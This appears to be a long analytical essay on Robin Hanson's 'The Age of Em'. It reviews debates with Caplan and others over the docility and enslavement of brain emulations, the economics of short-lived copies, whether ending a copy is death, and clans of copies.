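Hanson agreed that emulations would be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that human workers have already varied widely in both respects. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Modern employees accept being ranked more openly and given more orders at work than most foragers or farmers would have tolerated. Yet people today can still understand the people of those periods by comparing those people to themselves.

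Robin Hanson thought extreme docility was implausible because it is not especially productive. He suggested that the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to what emulations would be like. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to the Slate Star Codex review, he argued that a mind focused only on its current task would miss hidden problems and opportunities that a wandering mind finds. He added that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, and that people who build good relationships at work often do better than those who only complete their tasks.

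The economists Hanson and Caplan agreed that, as Hanson put it in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a competitive economy would look for the combinations of people, mental adjustments, training and work habits that produce the most per subjective minute. Hanson had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and had found none suggesting that robot-like people did best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan, who had not cited any sources, for some that supported the view that they did.

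Hanson has the better evidence, but it comes from people who chose their own careers. Billionaires and heads of state reached the top partly by bargaining, attracting supporters and defeating rivals. Those abilities helped them personally, but an employer looking for someone to check invoices might not want to pay for such skills.

The dispute is difficult partly because it treats love of work, docility and enterprise as if they came together. Love of work lowers the pay a mind requires and increases the hours it will work, which benefits almost anyone who hires or finances it. Docility reduces the cost of supervision and bargaining, which mainly benefits the boss. Enterprise, meaning a readiness to spot and pursue opportunities, benefits whoever shares in the profits. An enterprising clerk who notices that half the invoices it checks are unnecessary might leave to sell the idea to a competitor,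 whereas a docile clerk might keep checking them without mentioning it.

Hanson's forecasts include traits that conflict with docility. He expects emulations to be agreeable, conscientious and law-abiding, but also to defy rules and authority more when young. At work, he expects them to act like ambitious people who gain and keep power, by promoting themselves, flattering their bosses and asking directly for what they want.

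Which of the three traits spreads most also depends on who decides when to make copies. If emulations make their own decisions about copying and investment, a lineage needs enterprise to grow. If humans own the emulations, as Caplan assumes, docile minds could multiply without any enterprise because their owners would make those decisions. Love of work should spread in both cases. Docility is most likely to spread in large trades with routine tasks, which could employ many copies, so Caplan might be right about most workers even if Hanson is right about managers and inventors.

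### How quickly one lineage could take over

In 1994 Hanson thought that the values of emulations might evolve "very fast indeed". The speed depends on how large an advantage the favoured minds have. Suppose most of the workforce doubles whenever the economy doubles, while one lineage grows 5% faster, doubling 1.05 times in the same period. Each time the economy doubles, that lineage grows by about 3.5% relative to the rest of the workforce (a factor of 2^0.05).

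If the lineage starts with 1 worker in every 1,000, there are 999 other workers for each of its members. To reach half the workforce, it has to grow 999-fold relative to the others:

2^(0.05 × n) = 999, so n ≈ 200 doublings

Hanson's emulation era lasts only one or two calendar years. If the economy doubles every month, that allows 12 to 24 doublings. Over 24 doublings, the ratio of the lineage to the rest of the workforce rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, so the lineage grows from 0.1% of the workforce to 0.23%. A larger advantage would produce a much larger share.

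| How much faster the lineage grows | Share after 24 doublings, starting from 0.1% | Doublings needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23% | 200 |
| 20% | 2.7% | 50 |
| 50% | 80% | 20 |
| 100% | 99.99% | 10 |

Two hundred doublings would multiply the economy by about 10^60, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Long before then, growth would have to stop or slow enormously. A lineage with a 5% advantage would therefore have to gain most of its share by replacing other workers in an economy that was no longer growing much. This slow pace is consistent with *Variations*, a late chapter of Hanson's book, in which he expects the top few clans to increase their share of jobs and capital only slowly during the era.

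The first choice of templates has a much larger effect, and that effect comes before the economy has doubled once. If 1,000 people out of eight billion supply nearly all the emulations, copies of one in eight million people make up almost the whole emulated workforce. A group that started at that share and grew 5% faster than everyone else would need about 460 doublings of the economy to reach half the workforce.

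Employers can also replace a more expensive lineage without waiting for a rival to outgrow it. Suppose the wage for a given amount of work has fallen to $5,000 a year and one lineage costs $5,250 a year to do the same work equally well, so each of its copies loses $250 a year. Employers can erase those copies and load the cheaper mind onto the same machines. The cheaper lineage has to double only about ten times to expand from 1 worker in 1,000 to nearly all of them, and the economy need not grow at all. Customer loyalty or special skills might slow the replacement, and the more expensive lineage could survive in jobs it did better.

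A 5% difference therefore matters far more when it affects the price of work than when it affects how quickly a lineage builds wealth. A willingness to live on little could spread through a trade within months. Patience and a good attitude to risk mostly affect the growth of wealth, so they would hardly spread during a two-year era unless the first templates already had them or lenders deliberately financed people who did. The character of the early emulation economy would depend mainly on who volunteered for scanning, which of them employers and lenders picked, and who could do the work most cheaply.

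## Would emulations be free workers or property

So far the emulated lawyer has signed contracts, borrowed money and kept what she earned. A court might instead treat her as a file owned by whoever paid for the scan. Her owner would then decide how often to copy her, what work she did and who received her wages. Hanson and Caplan spent much of the summer of 2016 arguing about which outcome was more likely.

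In the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson divided the ownership of a person into three property rights: control over her pain, her actions and her income. A person is a slave when someone else holds all three. Owners and workers can also split these rights, and Hanson described four common arrangements. The last column of the table applies these arrangements to the emulated lawyer.

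| Arrangement | How it works | Historical example | The emulated lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner directs the work closely and threatens pain | Galley rowers, cotton pickers | Reviews whatever contracts she receives, or suffers for it |
| Mixed control | The worker decides many details, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status | Many domestic slaves | Manages her own clients and keeps a tenth of the fees |
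| Debt | The worker owes a fixed sum or a share of income, but chooses her own job and home | Sharecroppers, some slaves in southern US cities | Takes any job she likes and pays her creditor each month |
| Ransom | The worker or her associates buy the rights back, often on credit | Slaves who bought their freedom | Her clan pays for her release |

Free employees accept something like mixed control during working hours. Hanson thought the main difference between such employees and slaves under mixed control was how easily each could change jobs. A copy who borrows money for her hardware starts life under the debt arrangement. Hanson's dispute with Caplan is therefore mostly about how many emulations would live under full control.

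### Caplan's case for slavery

In July 2016 Caplan wrote that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He gave five reasons:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, and neither would their legal systems.
2. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in, so anyone who wanted slaves could have them.
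3. Morals and law aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners can't tell exactly how much each worker could do.
4. Copying would give owners that information. An owner could offer a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish later copies who did less.
5. Human control would last, because treating emulations well would cost more as their numbers grew, and because owners would have selected them for docility.

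Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers. A reader who accepts all five reasons but thinks emulations would feel pain should conclude the opposite.

Neither side has good evidence about whether people would sympathize with emulations. In a later Econlib post, Caplan predicted that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. He cited *Twilight Zone* episodes in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn someone is a machine. Readers replied with stories in which people feel guilty about hurting robots. Hanson's better argument is that the first emulations would appear in a world that already forbids slavery, though those laws would protect them only if courts counted an emulation as a person.

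Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that the first scans would destroy the brain, so volunteers would have to expect decent treatment. This also counts against the claim that creators could choose whom to enslave, because they could not scan a leading surgeon, send her home and put the emulation to work against its will.

This gives the first volunteers a strong bargaining position, but only until they are scanned. If the company then broke its promises, the original surgeon would be dead and the emulation might have no right to sue. She could protect herself by leaving money to a trust that would enforce the contract. Other early candidates could not bargain at all. Hanson expects companies to scan promising young children soon after the first adults, and he had earlier guessed that many of the first emulations would come from frozen patients.

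Hanson also conceded that if the law allowed slavery and somebody enslaved a single productive emulation, copies of it could fill every job in which slavery was profitable. This could happen even if the first hundred volunteers were treated well and only the next one made a bad bargain. He therefore thought the number of slaves would depend mainly on how many jobs slaves could do more cheaply than free workers.

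In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Caplan imagined an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output is below the 90th percentile. The owner would have to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. Owners who don't know what their slaves can do therefore have to set lower quotas or also offer rewards. If every worker were a copy of the same person, the owner would know what each one could do and could threaten them without carrying out many pointless punishments.

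Peter McCluskey, who wrote the Bayesian Investor review, objected in a comment under Caplan's post that Caplan's method works only if tasks stay much the same over long periods. An owner could give 30 copies of the lawyer the same 50-page contract and learn how quickly she can review it, but he would not learn how long she should need to negotiate a merger with opponents who keep changing their demands. The copies would also diverge after a few years in different jobs. The method suits brief, repetitive tasks that start from the same snapshot.

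### Would human control last?

The claim that human control would last depends heavily on emulations being docile. Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend money frightening them. Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, that owners would value docility above every other quality only if slaves rebelled often and at great cost. Owners would then have to put up with expensive rebellions or choose workers who lacked initiative, and either would help firms that employed free workers.

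Selection for docility would have to work almost perfectly to keep emulations from seizing human property. In his June review for Econlib, Caplan considered what would happen if emulations were as independent as Hanson expects. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, the risk would be about 40% per calendar year, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. Caplan was arguing that Hanson's emulations would be dangerous, and he expected selection for docility to remove the danger. But at that rate, even a risk of 0.05% per generation adds up to about 5% a year.

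### Which jobs suit coercion

Hanson relied on research on worker motivation, which suggests that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical jobs. Caplan replied that this research covers people who are free to quit. An employer who hurt such workers would lose them, so the absence of torture in modern offices is weak evidence of how well it would work on people who couldn't leave.

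Caplan's main example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked under threat of execution and quickly produced a bomb. This shows that frightened people can do difficult research, but it is weaker evidence that fear improved their work, because American scientists who could resign had already built a bomb. Hanson said that slaves in Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany were generally unproductive. Caplan agreed, but said that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies, not to maximise output.

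The economist Stefano Fenoaltea gives a more systematic account in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984). He distinguishes effort-intensive work, which mostly requires exertion, from care-intensive work, which requires attention and good judgement. Supervision and pain can make people exert themselves, but ordinary rewards are better at making them careful. In the silver mines of late colonial Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while free, skilled men cut it from the seam.

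Fenoaltea draws partly on research showing that stress helps with physical exertion but can interfere with thought. He cites an estimate that no more than 20 to 25% of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. Fear can also stop people from passing on information. A reader of Caplan's posts on Econlib described employing a prisoner on work release who could not risk disagreeing with him, because any complaint could send the prisoner back to a real cell. The man became more productive when he returned as a free worker.

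Caplan and Fenoaltea explain the milder treatment of skilled slaves differently. Caplan thinks owners treated artisans well because they couldn't tell how much artisans were able to produce. If so, skilled emulations would lose this protection, because copying would give owners better information. Fenoaltea argues that harsh treatment makes careful work worse, and better information would not change that. An owner might know exactly how well an emulated surgeon can operate and still be unable to make her operate that well by threatening her. Most work for emulations would be mental, so Fenoaltea's account favours Hanson.

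### What slavery cost, and who paid

Hanson also argued in his literature review that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and that about 0.3% of the world's people are slaves today, mostly because of debt. Most slaves in history were captured in war. Owners seldom raised slaves from birth, because interest rates were too high for such a slow investment. That obstacle would do little to deter ownership of emulations, since an owner could copy a trained adult in an afternoon.

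Hanson wrongly put slaves at about 10% of the population of the US South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) gave shares ranging from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. The 10% figure is closer to the national share, which was 13% just before the Civil War. Slavery could therefore dominate a region where the main crops suited it, even though it was uncommon worldwide.

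Hansen also objected that historians do not regard indentured servitude as a form of slavery. Hanson had suggested that poor credit markets might explain why American owners didn't let slaves buy their freedom with borrowed money, but Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets. Those markets served slave buyers, however, and Hornbeck and Logan (2025) note in *One Giant Leap* that enslaved people found it very hard to borrow against their future earnings. An emulation without legal standing would have the same problem, however efficient the banks were, and could not count on debt or ransom to escape full control.

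Hornbeck and Logan estimate that emancipation produced gains equivalent to a rise of 4% to 35% in US productivity. The gains come from counting the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people. Hornbeck and Logan assume that emancipation reduced output, and they report that farm output in the slave states fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880.

The 35% estimate values this cost at $420 per enslaved person per year, based on what people will typically pay to reduce their risk of death. Enslavers paid about $60 a year per person, including maintenance and the annual cost of the purchase price. For four million people, the $360 difference comes to $1.44 billion, or 35% of the country's output in 1860. The 4% estimate counts only the extra pay that freed people would have needed to accept gang labour, which raises the cost to about $100 a year.

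This supports Caplan on one point, because slave owners could profit from a system that did enormous harm, most of which fell on others. Economists still disagree about the details. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) list three features of slavery at the centre of a long debate about its economic effects, including the power to make people work harder than they would have chosen. If emulations can suffer, their owners could likewise make money while causing losses much larger than their profits, but Caplan believes they can't, in which case this kind of loss disappears.

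### An owner who checks once a day

Hanson thought technology would make emulations easier to watch and harder to lose. McCluskey thought human owners would face a practical difficulty because their workers would live so much faster than they do. A profile of Hanson in The Chronicle of Higher Education gives a figure of 1,000 times human speed. At that rate, an owner who checks once a day leaves the worker alone for 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, between checks.

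| Speed-up | Subjective time between daily checks | Time between checks needed to see the worker once per subjective week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 7 days |
| 10 | 10 days | 17 hours |
| 100 | More than 3 months | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 10 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 0.6 seconds |

McCluskey's own figure for ordinary workers was three or four years, which would mean a speed-up of roughly 1,100 to 1,500. He compared them with sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, a setting quite unlike those in which slavery worked well. The fastest managers might work for millennia between checks. He expected firms that waited for human decisions to lose business to firms whose managers could act on their own, or to firms that emulations had founded. Emulations could not openly own such firms if every country treated them as property, but it might be enough for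 one country to allow it.

Owners could reduce the problem by pausing a worker until they had inspected her work, though this would waste most of her speed. They could use software to record everything she did. They could also copy her and question the copy without her knowing, which no slaveholder in history could do. For complicated work, the most useful overseers would probably be other emulations running at the same speed. McCluskey expected these overseers to sympathize with their workers much as human managers do, since overseers and workers would both be emulations. Caplan could answer that owners would choose unsympathetic overseers, as he believes plantation owners did.

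McCluskey's calculation therefore counts mainly against direct supervision by humans. An owner could still coerce emulations through a chain of fast overseers, but would need hardware for each overseer and would have to trust them.

### What an owner gains when wages are low

How much an owner could spend on overseers depends on what free workers earn. In the invented example from the discussion of wages, an emulation costs $5,000 a year to run. When the first copies arrive and the wage is still $100,000, a slave owner pays only the running cost and so saves $95,000 a year per worker compared with an employer of free labour. Copying then drives the wage down whether the workers are free or not, and almost all of this saving disappears.

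Fenoaltea makes the same point about human labour in a footnote, citing the economist Evsey Domar. If workers are so plentiful that an extra one produces no more than she needs to subsist, nobody has a reason to own her.

Hanson's emulations would earn a little more than subsistence. In a reply under the Bayesian Investor review, a commenter, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10% above it would be typical. In the example, where subsistence costs $5,000 a year, a free worker would then earn $5,500 and an owner would save $500 a year by enslaving her. If owning slaves required one extra overseer for every ten workers, and each overseer also cost $5,000 to run, the overseers would use up the whole saving. Even without extra supervision, the slave would cost more per unit of work if she produced over 9% less than a free worker.

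If coerced work were even slightly cheaper after all expenses, the owners of coerced workers could undercut free workers and take over a trade, just as a cheaper lineage could replace a more expensive one. Free workers would have the same advantage if coerced work cost slightly more. A commenter on Hanson's post about slavery noted that with costs this close, minor legal obstacles or a mild preference among customers could also decide the result. The outcome might differ by trade, with coercion winning in routine work and free labour winning where care matters.

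Low wages would also push fewer emulations than humans into slavery. In past famines, people sometimes sold themselves or their children to get food. An emulation whose income fell by half could run at half speed, which would cut her hardware bill roughly in half. Hanson expected many emulations to do this and stay free.

Owners would have the strongest motive for slavery early on, when wages were high and lawmakers were still deciding the legal status of emulations. They would still have a motive later in specialised trades. In the earlier example, a small trade had room for only 100 copies, and each earned an extra $10,000 a year to repay the cost of training. If the copies were enslaved, that money would go to their owner instead of their clan, even after the training had paid for itself.

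### Stolen copies

Regardless of the law, a thief could enslave a copy of an emulation just by copying her snapshot. The original might never notice, because she would still be at work with all her memories. One reader who reviewed *The Age of Em* concluded that piracy of minds leads almost directly to slavery, and that a healthy emulation society would need much better computer security.

The stolen copy would be in a worse position than almost any human captive. The thief would control her hardware and every message she sent or received, so she could not escape or call for help. He might not have to threaten her, because he could imitate her usual office and give her ordinary-looking work. If she became suspicious, he could delete her, restore the snapshot and use what he had learned to tell a more convincing story. The restored copy would not remember the earlier attempts.

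As with legal slavery, the profit from stealing emulations would depend on wages. A stolen accountant who earns $5,500 and costs $5,000 to run would bring in $500 a year, hardly enough to justify hiding a computer. Ten stolen specialists who each earned $10,000 above their running costs would bring in $100,000, provided the thief could sell their work without revealing who had done it. Some minds would be worth stealing for what they know. A thief could run a copy of a bank's security chief for one afternoon to get her to explain how the bank protects its accounts.

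### Freedom to quit and control of reward

Emulations could have legal rights and still find it almost impossible to leave their employers. After Britain abolished slavery in the West Indies in 1838, former owners used what UCLA Anderson Review calls legal coercion to keep workers on their plantations. Hornbeck and Logan, drawing on earlier work by Naidu, describe how, after emancipation, the American South restricted Black workers' movement and held down their wages. The right to resign is of little use to a worker on an island with few employers. An emulation whose employer also rents out the only hardware she can afford would be in a similar position, because to quit she would have to find other hardware to run on.

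A more direct threat is that an employer might change what the emulated lawyer wants. The Overcoming Bias post on the debate quotes Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex, who worries that capitalism and democracy now protect people partly because they depend on human values, and that they will stop depending on them. One way this could happen is through control over an emulation's *reward centres*, the brain circuits that make some experiences feel good and worth repeating. If the lawyer can resign every January, her employer could spend each December making thoughts of renewing her contract intensely pleasant and thoughts of leaving slightly sickening. She would renew every year without being threatened, and tell any inspector that she loves her job.

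This possibility weakens Hanson's case against slavery, which relies heavily on the claim that coercion damages motivation. In Fenoaltea's account, fear is part of what makes workers careless. An owner who could make a worker feel enthusiastic might get careful, inventive work from her even though she could not leave. He would still need to know what good work looked like in order to reward it. If he rewarded the number of contracts reviewed, she might come to love reviewing them quickly, even if she did it badly.

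The Winding Number's *A review of "Age of Em" by Robin Hanson* (2020), a post on a personal blog, goes further and argues that software has no natural starting point from which to measure reward and punishment, because training a neural network to gain a reward is mathematically the same as training it to avoid a loss. This is true of the training calculation but doesn't carry over easily to an emulation, which would reproduce a person's responses to pain and pleasure and would presumably find one much worse than the other. The post is more persuasive about who sets the starting point, since an employer could lower the lawyer's ordinary mood and then describe its return to normal as a bonus.

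How soon employers could do this depends on how much they can alter a mind. Hanson's reference case allows only limited adjustments, but changing the strength of an existing feeling may require far less understanding than redesigning a skill. As one check, a court could restore a snapshot of the emulation from before her first contract, show her what her later self agreed to, and ask whether she would have agreed to it. This would work only if her employer didn't hold the only copy.

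## Copies made for one task and then ended

When wages are close to the cost of running a mind, hardware is an employer's main expense, and a sleeping emulation uses hardware without producing anything. Shulman's method of starting a fresh copy for each short job and deleting it afterwards avoids most of that waste.

Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an emulation economy, often in tasks that take about a subjective hour. To find a worker's best state for copying, the operator lets her rest and saves snapshots through the day. Hanson estimates that emulations can afford to save their state at least every five subjective minutes, so one 16-hour waking day could supply 192 snapshots. The operator tests copies from several snapshots and keeps the one whose copies work best.

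### Holidays, plumbers and long jobs

An employer can copy an emulation that was saved in a good mood. In an example from Slate Star Codex, an employer gives one emulation a holiday every day. Each morning he makes a thousand copies of her, has them work for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, yet about 99.9% of the employer's emulations are at work at any moment. He could spend even less by paying for one holiday and reusing the snapshot from the end of it.

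Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that people may be most productive in most jobs when they feel "joyful eagerness". If so, employers would have a selfish reason to copy happy workers.

In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who keeps some memory of his work. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, and each does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers a lifetime of two-hour working days. But each day the copies together work 2,000 hours and have 22 hours off, so work takes up about 99% of the time they experience.

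For longer jobs, Shulman suggests that a worker could first learn the details, and the operator could then save a second snapshot of her and use copies of it for the separate parts. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to read the background file on a merger, and the agreement has 100 clauses that each take an hour to draft. If she reads the file once and 100 copies of her then draft one clause each, the job takes 110 hours of work. If every copy had to read the file, it would take 1,100 hours.

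The copies can't learn from one another as they work, so the lawyer drafting clause 80 won't know what her copy noticed in clause 12. Hanson's software developer handles this problem by designing the main modules and how they connect before he splits into one copy per module. Those copies split again for smaller parts. As each part passes its tests, most of the copies that worked on it end and one stays to test the larger piece, until a single developer is left with the whole program.

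### How much hardware the method saves

According to a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted by Slate Star Codex, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% for each minute of work, and rest restores about 1% per minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover. The worker needs 66 minutes of hardware time for every 60 minutes of work, so breaks take up about 9% of her working day.

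Replacing the worker every hour with a rested copy removes the breaks and raises output by 10%. Even shorter tasks would add at most about another 3%, because a copy that starts the hour at full productivity and ends it at 94% already averages 97%.

Most of the saving comes from skipping sleep and leisure. An emulation that works eight hours a day occupies its hardware for 24, so filling the whole day with work triples the output. The table combines this with the saving on breaks, on the assumption that copies are always busy and start instantly. Output is in hours of work by a fully rested copy.

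| Use of one machine | Output per 24 hours | Gain from switching to one-hour copies |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, 40-hour week | 5.0 | 4.6 times |
| One worker, 8 hours every day | 7.1 | 3.3 times |
| One worker, 12 hours every day | 10.6 | 2.2 times |
| One worker, 16 hours every day | 14.1 | 1.7 times |
| One-hour copies, all day | 23.3 | – |

Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by "a factor of two or three". That fits the middle rows, and he expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. Shulman's "severalfold" requires either a comparison with someone who takes weekends off or a worker whose best hours are much more productive than her ordinary rested ones. If her best hours were 50% more productive, the gain over a 12-hour worker would rise from 2.2 to 3.3 times. Shulman thinks the gap between best and ordinary rested hours could be very large, because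 boredom and distraction reduce output as well as tiredness does, but he doesn't estimate it.

The same fatigue figures are a reason not to work each holiday copy for 24 hours. If performance kept falling by 0.1% a minute, a copy that took no breaks would be useless after 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours. The employer would do better to run 24 one-hour copies in succession.

An emulation who refused to work this way and instead worked 12 hours a day would need about 2.2 times as much hardware to match the output of a series of short-lived copies. When pay barely covers the cost of hardware, she could stay in business only if her experience made her more than twice as productive as they were.

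### What the copies forget

Ending a copy after one task discards what it learned, and sometimes that experience would make a large difference. A reader on Econlib suggested starting an emulated chef, asking for a recipe and switching the chef off. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A chef copy might discover that the fishmonger sells stale fish, but the next copy would start without knowing this.

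Copies could leave notes for their successors, but if each one-hour copy spent 20 minutes reading them, a third of the output would be lost and the gain over a 12-hour worker would fall from 2.2 to about 1.5 times. At around 33 minutes of reading, the gain would disappear. The method therefore suits jobs that a competent stranger could start at once, such as checking a standard contract, but works poorly for a long negotiation.

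An employer could also keep one copy from each batch and use it as the next template, as with the plumber. That would preserve one copy's experience and lose that of the other 999. The plumber would not remember most of his customers on his next visit.

Hanson noted that an emulation might be sad to lose a friend whose other copies remember nothing of their conversations. His remedy is to copy whole teams together and end them together, so that each person's friends are mostly inside the team. This protects the friendships while they last, but the team's shared knowledge is still lost when the team ends.

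Storing a snapshot should cost much less than losing a copy's experience when it ends. One snapshot can serve any number of copies, and if emulations can afford to save themselves every five minutes, storage must be cheap compared with running them. Starting a copy could take a larger share of machine time for fast workers. A one-second loading delay is trivial for a copy doing a one-hour task at human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, the task takes 3.6 seconds, so the same delay would add 28% to the time on the machine.

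For some jobs, it is useful that a copy's memories are lost when it ends. Hanson imagines copies of police officers who search private records, report any crimes and then end, so that nothing else they saw is revealed. He also describes a sealed "safe" for settling disagreements that involve secrets. A company might want to convince a buyer that its secret process is worth the asking price. Each side puts a copy of its negotiator into the safe, and the seller's copy explains the process. The buyer's copy sends out a single yes or no, and both copies end. The buyer learns whether she would approve the price if she knew the secret, without learning the secret itself.

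### Is ending a copy death?

In his 1994 essay, Hanson compares ending a short-lived copy to forgetting a drunken party. The comparison implies that the ending is not death, because another emulation still remembers everything up to the moment of copying. In *The Age of Em*, emulations think of the copy's hour as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

The comparison works quite well for memory. At eleven, a drinker who will remember the party only up to eight o'clock can expect someone to wake up tomorrow with none of her thoughts from the past three hours. A copy near the end of its task is in much the same position. But the drinker's brain carries on, perhaps with small changes she can't explain, such as a new dislike of gin. Nothing continues from the copy's final state, and its original has been living a separate life all along. The comparison will therefore be more persuasive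 to people who think survival depends on memory and character than to those who think it depends on the same brain carrying on.

It also leaves open whether the hour was pleasant. A copy that expects an hour of pain has reason to dread it, even if nobody will remember it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. In a passage Shulman quotes, Parfit says "Relation R" is what matters, which means psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. *Connectedness* consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an old woman can be continuous with a child whose experiences she has forgotten.

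On this view, the lawyer who agrees to be copied has little to fear, because the original who goes home that evening will have nearly all her memories and plans. The copy is worse off at the end of its hour. It shares a past with the original, but the memories and intentions it formed during that hour will not continue in her. The loss is small after an hour and much larger after ten years, when the copy may have new friends and ambitions. Hanson leaves open whether identity fades gradually as copies diverge or breaks at some point.

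Shulman distinguishes an emulation's descendants from its "copy-siblings", the other copies made from the same ancestor. Before she is copied, the lawyer can regard both the one who goes home and the one who does the task as her future selves. Afterwards the two are siblings, and neither will become the other. If the short-lived copy cares only about its own future, it will take no comfort in the original's long life.

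An emulation that cares only about its descendants still has a reason to make them care about more than their own descendants. Shulman argues that if A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A will probably get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other. Before copying, A could therefore agree to training that will make its copies care about their siblings. A copy might also accept its end for the sake of a group, without any special view of identity.

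Philosophers are divided on the related question of whether a person survives a teletransporter that destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. The 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which asked this question, surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). Of the responses, 36.2% accepted or leaned towards survival, 31.1% chose death and 32.7% gave some other answer (Hicks, *What philosophers believe today*). The 2020 follow-up surveyed 1,785 philosophers and also asked whether someone survives if a digital emulation replaces her brain (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*).

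In both of these cases, the person has a single successor who continues from her last moment. A short-lived copy has no such successor, only a sibling with a shared past, so a philosopher willing to use the teletransporter could still think that deleting the copy kills someone.

### If the copy changes its mind

Slate Star Codex suggests that whether ending a copy is murder or forgetting hardly matters for the economy. Some emulations will see it as forgetting and volunteer, and employers can copy those few as often as they like, so the method could spread even if almost everyone else considered it murder. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), however, cautions that emulations of real people may not be so rational and may not want a short working life, even with a long retirement after it.

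Suppose the lawyer agrees to make a copy that will review one contract for an hour and then end. Half an hour in, the copy decides it wants to live. It can't complain that somebody else made the agreement, because it remembers agreeing. But the lawyer who agreed expected to go home that evening, and the copy now knows it won't.

Hanson's 1994 test for agreeing to be copied was whether the copy would find its life worth living. A copy that lives for one rested, cheerful hour might easily meet that test. But the test compares that hour with never existing, while a copy that already exists is comparing the end of its life with another day.

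Volunteering to be copied is also weak evidence that the copies will cooperate. A selfish lawyer who regards her copies as other people might readily agree to have hundreds of them deleted, but each copy would be just as selfish and would regard her as the other person. Employers would need someone who still accepts the arrangement when she wakes up as the copy.

Employers could look for such people by running trials, but even rare refusals would add up. If an economy started a billion one-hour copies a day and one in 1,000 changed its mind, a million copies a day would end unwillingly. Refusals might also come in waves, since copies from the same snapshot would tend to react alike to upsetting news. An employer who saw few refusals would still need to know whether the copies were content or had realised that objecting was useless.

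Letting a copy live can take little hardware if it runs slowly or is paused. Suppose one copy in 100 refuses to end. Running each refuser at human speed for a year would take 8,760 hours of hardware time, or about 88 hours for every one-hour task, which would wipe out the savings. Guaranteeing refusers that year would also give more copies a reason to refuse. Running them at a thousandth of human speed would take about five minutes of hardware time per task for each year of retirement. Pausing a refuser and saving its state would need only storage.

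Hanson suggested slow retirement in 2012 as a less stressful alternative to ending copies. Offering it to every copy would be a much larger commitment, since one machine running one-hour copies at human speed would produce 24 retirees a day. If the retirees ran at a thousandth of human speed, after about six weeks they would together need as much computing as one full-speed worker. They would need far more memory than that worker, because a slow emulation needs about as much memory as a fast one, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. They would also be exposed to outside events, since a century of wars and bankruptcies would pass in about five subjective weeks.

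Bostrom proposed an "escape hatch" that would let emulations choose death if their lives became too bad. That would protect a copy that was miserable during its task. A copy that wanted to go on living would instead need the right to have its state saved before the operator reused the machine, and someone would have to decide when, if ever, to restart it.

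## Clans of copies and superorganisms

Suppose 1,000 copies of the emulated lawyer practise tax law, and the government rewrites the tax code. Learning the new code takes ten weeks. If each copy studies alone, on hardware that costs $5,000 a year per copy, together they spend about $960,000 on machine time. The copies are a clan because they descend from one person, but nothing else connects them, and they may compete for the same clients.

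A clan that acts together could pay one member to study the code and write a guide for the others. This requires a shared fund and some trust, but every member keeps her life and her job. In a superorganism, one member would study the code, the other 999 would let the operator delete them, and 999 copies of the one who studied would replace them. The studying would cost about $960. The 999 deleted members would lose their recent memories or their lives, depending on how one regards deletion.

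### What a clan can do without anyone dying

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. Clans would act as units when raising money, bargaining over wages, buying goods and taking part in politics. They would also share legal liability. If one copy embezzled $1 million and a court charged its clan of 10,000, each member would owe $100. This would give members a reason to watch each other, and a client could trust a copy she had never met.

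In the blog post *Em Redistribution*, Hanson writes that clan members would be closer than siblings, though perhaps less close than one person is to herself at different ages. He expects each clan to decide for itself how to divide money among its members. Close relatives don't automatically end up equal, and he reports that in the United States financial inequality between siblings is three times as large as inequality between families.

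Strong trust inside a clan can harm everyone outside it. Hanson's post *Beware Extended Family* describes farming societies in which clans organised production, marriage, law, war and insurance, and people felt little duty to treat outsiders fairly. Industrial economies grew rich by relying on firms, cities and nations instead. Hanson expects favouritism within clans of copies to cause more trouble than family favouritism does today, especially among professional experts. For example, shareholders could put little trust in an audit if the auditor and the accountant were copies of the same person.

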